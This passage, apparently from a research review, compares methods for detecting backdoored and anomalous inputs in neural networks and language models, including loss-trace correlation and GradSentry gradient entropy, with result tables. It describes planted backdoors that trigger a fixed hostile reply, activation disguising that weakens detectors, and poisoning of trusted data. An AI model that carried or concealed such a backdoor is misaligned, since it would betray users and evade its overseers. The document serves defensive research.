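$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,\ell') \approx g^{\top}\Sigma\, g', \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the sampled parameters, $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss on trusted data, $\beta$ sets how strongly that loss constrains the parameters, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they are pulled towards their trained values. For a single input, $g^{\top}\Sigma g$ is the inverse-curvature score, up to scaling. Correlation divides by the square roots of both inputs' scores, so the lengths of the gradients cancel and only their directions matter.

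Suppose a model has three parameters with curvatures 99, 0 and 0, and $\beta=\gamma=1$. The sampler gives the first direction a weight of 0.01 and the two flat directions a weight of 1. The table compares three test gradients with a trusted input's gradient, $(10,1,0)$.

| Test gradient | Ordinary cosine | Predicted loss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0, 3) | 0.31 | 0.02 |
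| (1, 3, 0) | 0.41 | 0.73 |

Keenan and colleagues expect anomalous gradients to lie mainly in flat directions. A backdoor has to leave ordinary predictions intact, and changing the parameters along a sharply curved direction would raise the loss on ordinary inputs, so normal testing would probably reveal the backdoor. But the last row of the table shows that lying in a flat direction isn't enough for detection, because the trusted gradient has a small component along the same direction and the weighting magnifies it into a high correlation.

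They checked the geometry on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 most sharply curved directions held 90% of the squared length of clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to hold the same share for backdoored gradients. This difference alone separates the two groups only weakly. If every gradient component had the same sign as its trusted counterpart, the squared correlation would be 1.15 times as high for clean inputs as for backdoored ones, and the correlation itself only 7% higher. Signs probably matter more, because clean gradients tended to agree in sign with trusted ones, especially in the sharp directions, and backdoored gradients agreed less.

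The main experiments also used settings that give curvature little influence. For images, $\beta$ was 100 and $\gamma$ was 10,000, so a direction with a curvature of 100 gets half the weight of a flat one. The largest curvature that Park and colleagues measured on ID data for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was 203. For language models, $\beta$ was 10 and $\gamma$ was 50,000, so a direction gets half the weight of a flat one only when its curvature reaches 5,000.

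If the sampler follows the formula, the score is close to the cosine between two gradients, which is a normalised entry of the NTK. Computing those cosines directly would show whether the sampling adds anything. It might, because the formula ignores higher-order effects and, as Keenan and colleagues note, isn't strictly valid for real networks, whose Hessians are degenerate. However, Kreer and colleagues warn that sampling from such networks can introduce its own bias.

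### Results on planted backdoors

For images, Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. The defence effectiveness rating is the drop in the attack's success rate, minus the drop in ordinary accuracy, plus 1, all divided by 2. If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 87%, it scores $(0.90-0.05+1)/2=0.925$, while doing nothing scores 0.5.

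With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93. The next best defence, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each image with others and checks how uncertain the predictions become. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, and neither defence was much better than having none.

None of the seven competing defences was a standard activation-based detector such as the Mahalanobis score, so this test doesn't show that loss traces work better than activations. The thresholds for both STRIP and the new method also came from the test data.

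The language-model tests do include four activation-based detectors: two Mahalanobis versions, TED, which tracks an input's nearest neighbours through the layers, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained to reconstruct activations. One backdoor made the model give a fixed hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. Another gave the same reply whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. An attacker can also disguise a backdoor's activation patterns to look ordinary, and the last row covers such a model. The table shows AUROC in percent.

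| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Loss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2B, 1,024 training examples | 77.9 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 99.9 |
| Tag, Gemma 2B, 4,096 examples | 94.3 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Tag, Llama 8B, 4,096 examples | 97.3 | 97.4 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Occupation, Gemma 2B | 55.4 | 58.1 | 76.1 | 45.4 | 98.2 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2B | 66.0 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

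Loss traces scored at least 98% in every setting, and their lead was largest where activations were least informative. The replies may explain part of this result, because the method measures the loss on the reply, and every triggered reply was the same three words while ordinary replies varied. A search for those three words would also have found nearly all the triggered cases. A useful control would be to ask the model to quote the phrase, using a prompt without the trigger, and to check whether the detector still accepts the input.

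### Results on OOD images

For OOD images, Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss with the KL divergence between the model's original prediction and its prediction after each parameter change. They tested two versions. The first scores each image separately, using a form of correlation that also penalises differences in mean and spread. The second uses the whole test set and measures how far each image lies from the trusted ones in a map built from all the correlations. The table shows AUROC in percent on OpenOOD.

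| Detector | Near, CIFAR-10 | Near, CIFAR-100 | Far, CIFAR-10 | Far, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss traces, one image at a time | 86.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| Loss traces, whole test set | 85.2 | 76.9 | 93.9 | 86.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 80.2 | 93.0 | 82.4 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 77.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 80.9 | 91.2 | 79.8 |

When applied to one image at a time, the method did worse than nearest neighbours in all four columns of the table. The version given the whole test set at once did best on far OOD data, but it can use similarities among the OOD images, which the table's activation-based detectors can't do.

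On the 2-billion-parameter model, the method took about 12 seconds per prompt, while the activation-based detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it took 26 seconds. These times include the time spent sampling parameters, averaged over 939 inputs. Scoring another prompt later requires either saving the sampled parameters or repeating the sampling. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags.

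The trusted set can be small but has to be fairly clean. With 50 trusted images, the AUROC was 98.8% for one CIFAR-10 backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 99.7% to 87.8%.

### A spectrum inside a single gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradients against backdoors, but it filters poisoned examples out of a dataset before a language model is trained on it. Each training example comes with its answer, so the loss needs no substitute label.

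GradSentry computes each example's loss gradient with respect to the matrix that turns features into token logits. It keeps an eighth of the gradient's rows and an eighth of its columns, finds the 16 largest singular values and divides them by their sum. The score is the entropy of the resulting values, scaled so that it is near 0 if one singular value dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. GradSentry flags an example as poisoned if its score is above a threshold, which is the low point between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or 0.7 if there is no clear one.

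This spectrum is different from the spectrum of the gradient covariance, which describes how gradients vary from one sample to another. Two pairs of samples from a layer with four weights show that the two can disagree completely:

$$\text{Pair A: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{Pair B: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

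In pair A, each gradient has singular values 1 and 0, so its entropy is zero. But the two gradients are perpendicular when written as vectors, and their uncentred covariance has two equal eigenvalues. In pair B, each gradient has two equal singular values, so its entropy is as high as possible, but the gradients are identical and their uncentred covariance has only one nonzero eigenvalue. GradSentry would rate pair B as more suspicious. It doesn't compare a gradient's direction with those of ID gradients, so it doesn't need to store any record of them.

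The score would be useless at the final layer of an image classifier, where every per-sample gradient has rank one and zero entropy. It works for text because the gradient adds up one outer product per token,

$$G=\sum_t (p_t-e_{y_t})h_t^{\top},$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted distribution at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the feature.

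Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. CUBE clusters the model's hidden states, and GraCeFul clusters per-sample gradients. Recall is the share of poisoned examples found, and F1 combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The last column comes from a separate test on unpoisoned data.

| Filter | Recall | F1 | Clean examples kept when none are poisoned |
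|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 31–71% | 73.4% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | 94–100% | 79.4% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–99.9% | 97.2% |

GradSentry never missed a poisoned example, but it raised many false alarms on the WebQA dataset. Judging by the published F1 for one attack on that dataset, it discarded about 270 of roughly 3,060 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. Performance also depended heavily on the choice of weight matrix. F1 was 99.8% for the output matrix but about 18% for many earlier ones at the automatic threshold.

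Zhao and colleagues say the entropy is higher because a poisoned example must both preserve normal behaviour and teach the link between trigger and response. Answer length is a simpler possible explanation, because all four attacks append the same phrase to the answer, and a longer answer adds more outer products to the gradient. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a one-token answer always has zero entropy, while a ten-token answer can spread its gradient over ten directions. Clean examples with a harmless phrase of the same length appended to the answer would separate the two explanations, but the experiments include none.

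### From planted backdoors to natural anomalies

A backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms, and the tester knows exactly which one was active on each input. ARC recommends backdoors as a test for this reason, but considers them much more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter. One of its more natural examples, in which nobody planted either mechanism, is a story character who answers a factual question wrongly. The language model writing the story may produce the same wrong answer because it hasn't learned the right one, or because it has learned it but predicts that the character wouldn't know it.

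The flat-direction argument applies less well to bad habits that a model picks up from its training data. An attacker wants a backdoor to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, but a learned habit may affect ordinary predictions all the time. The parameters that support it would then lie in sharply curved directions, along with those for legitimate skills. The trusted inputs could also be compromised. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, its correct answers on trusted photographs depend on that shortcut, and its losses on new photographs will correlate well with its losses on the trusted ones.

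Tests on "quirky" language models come a little closer to natural anomalies, although researchers plant these behaviours too. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt names one character and to follow a faulty rule when it names another. On addition problems, Keenan and colleagues separated the two characters perfectly, even though both answer only "True" or "False". Differences in the replies therefore can't explain the result, but the names in the prompt could have helped.

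*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the task harder by using new names and more difficult questions at test time. A Mahalanobis score on activations, combined over layers, still reached an AUROC of 100% for addition on Llama 3.1 8B, so addition is too easy to show an advantage for loss traces.

Other tasks were far harder. On the same model, the detectors averaged 49% for questions about city populations and 53% for judging sentiment, although the model had learned to treat the two characters differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Scores based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, were worse overall than activation scores. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation scores failed, but simply combining the two kinds of information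 did not improve detection. Loss traces have not been tried on this harder version of the test.

Adversarial images, which are photographs with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail, provide some evidence from a network without a planted backdoor. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the version of Keenan and colleagues' method that uses the whole test set detected four kinds of adversarial image with AUROCs between 88.0% and 98.2%, though they give no activation-based results for comparison. These images exploit weaknesses that arose in normal training, but someone still had to construct the inputs.

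The theory also lags behind the experiments. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, reports that nobody has yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it works on explaining why models achieve a low loss.
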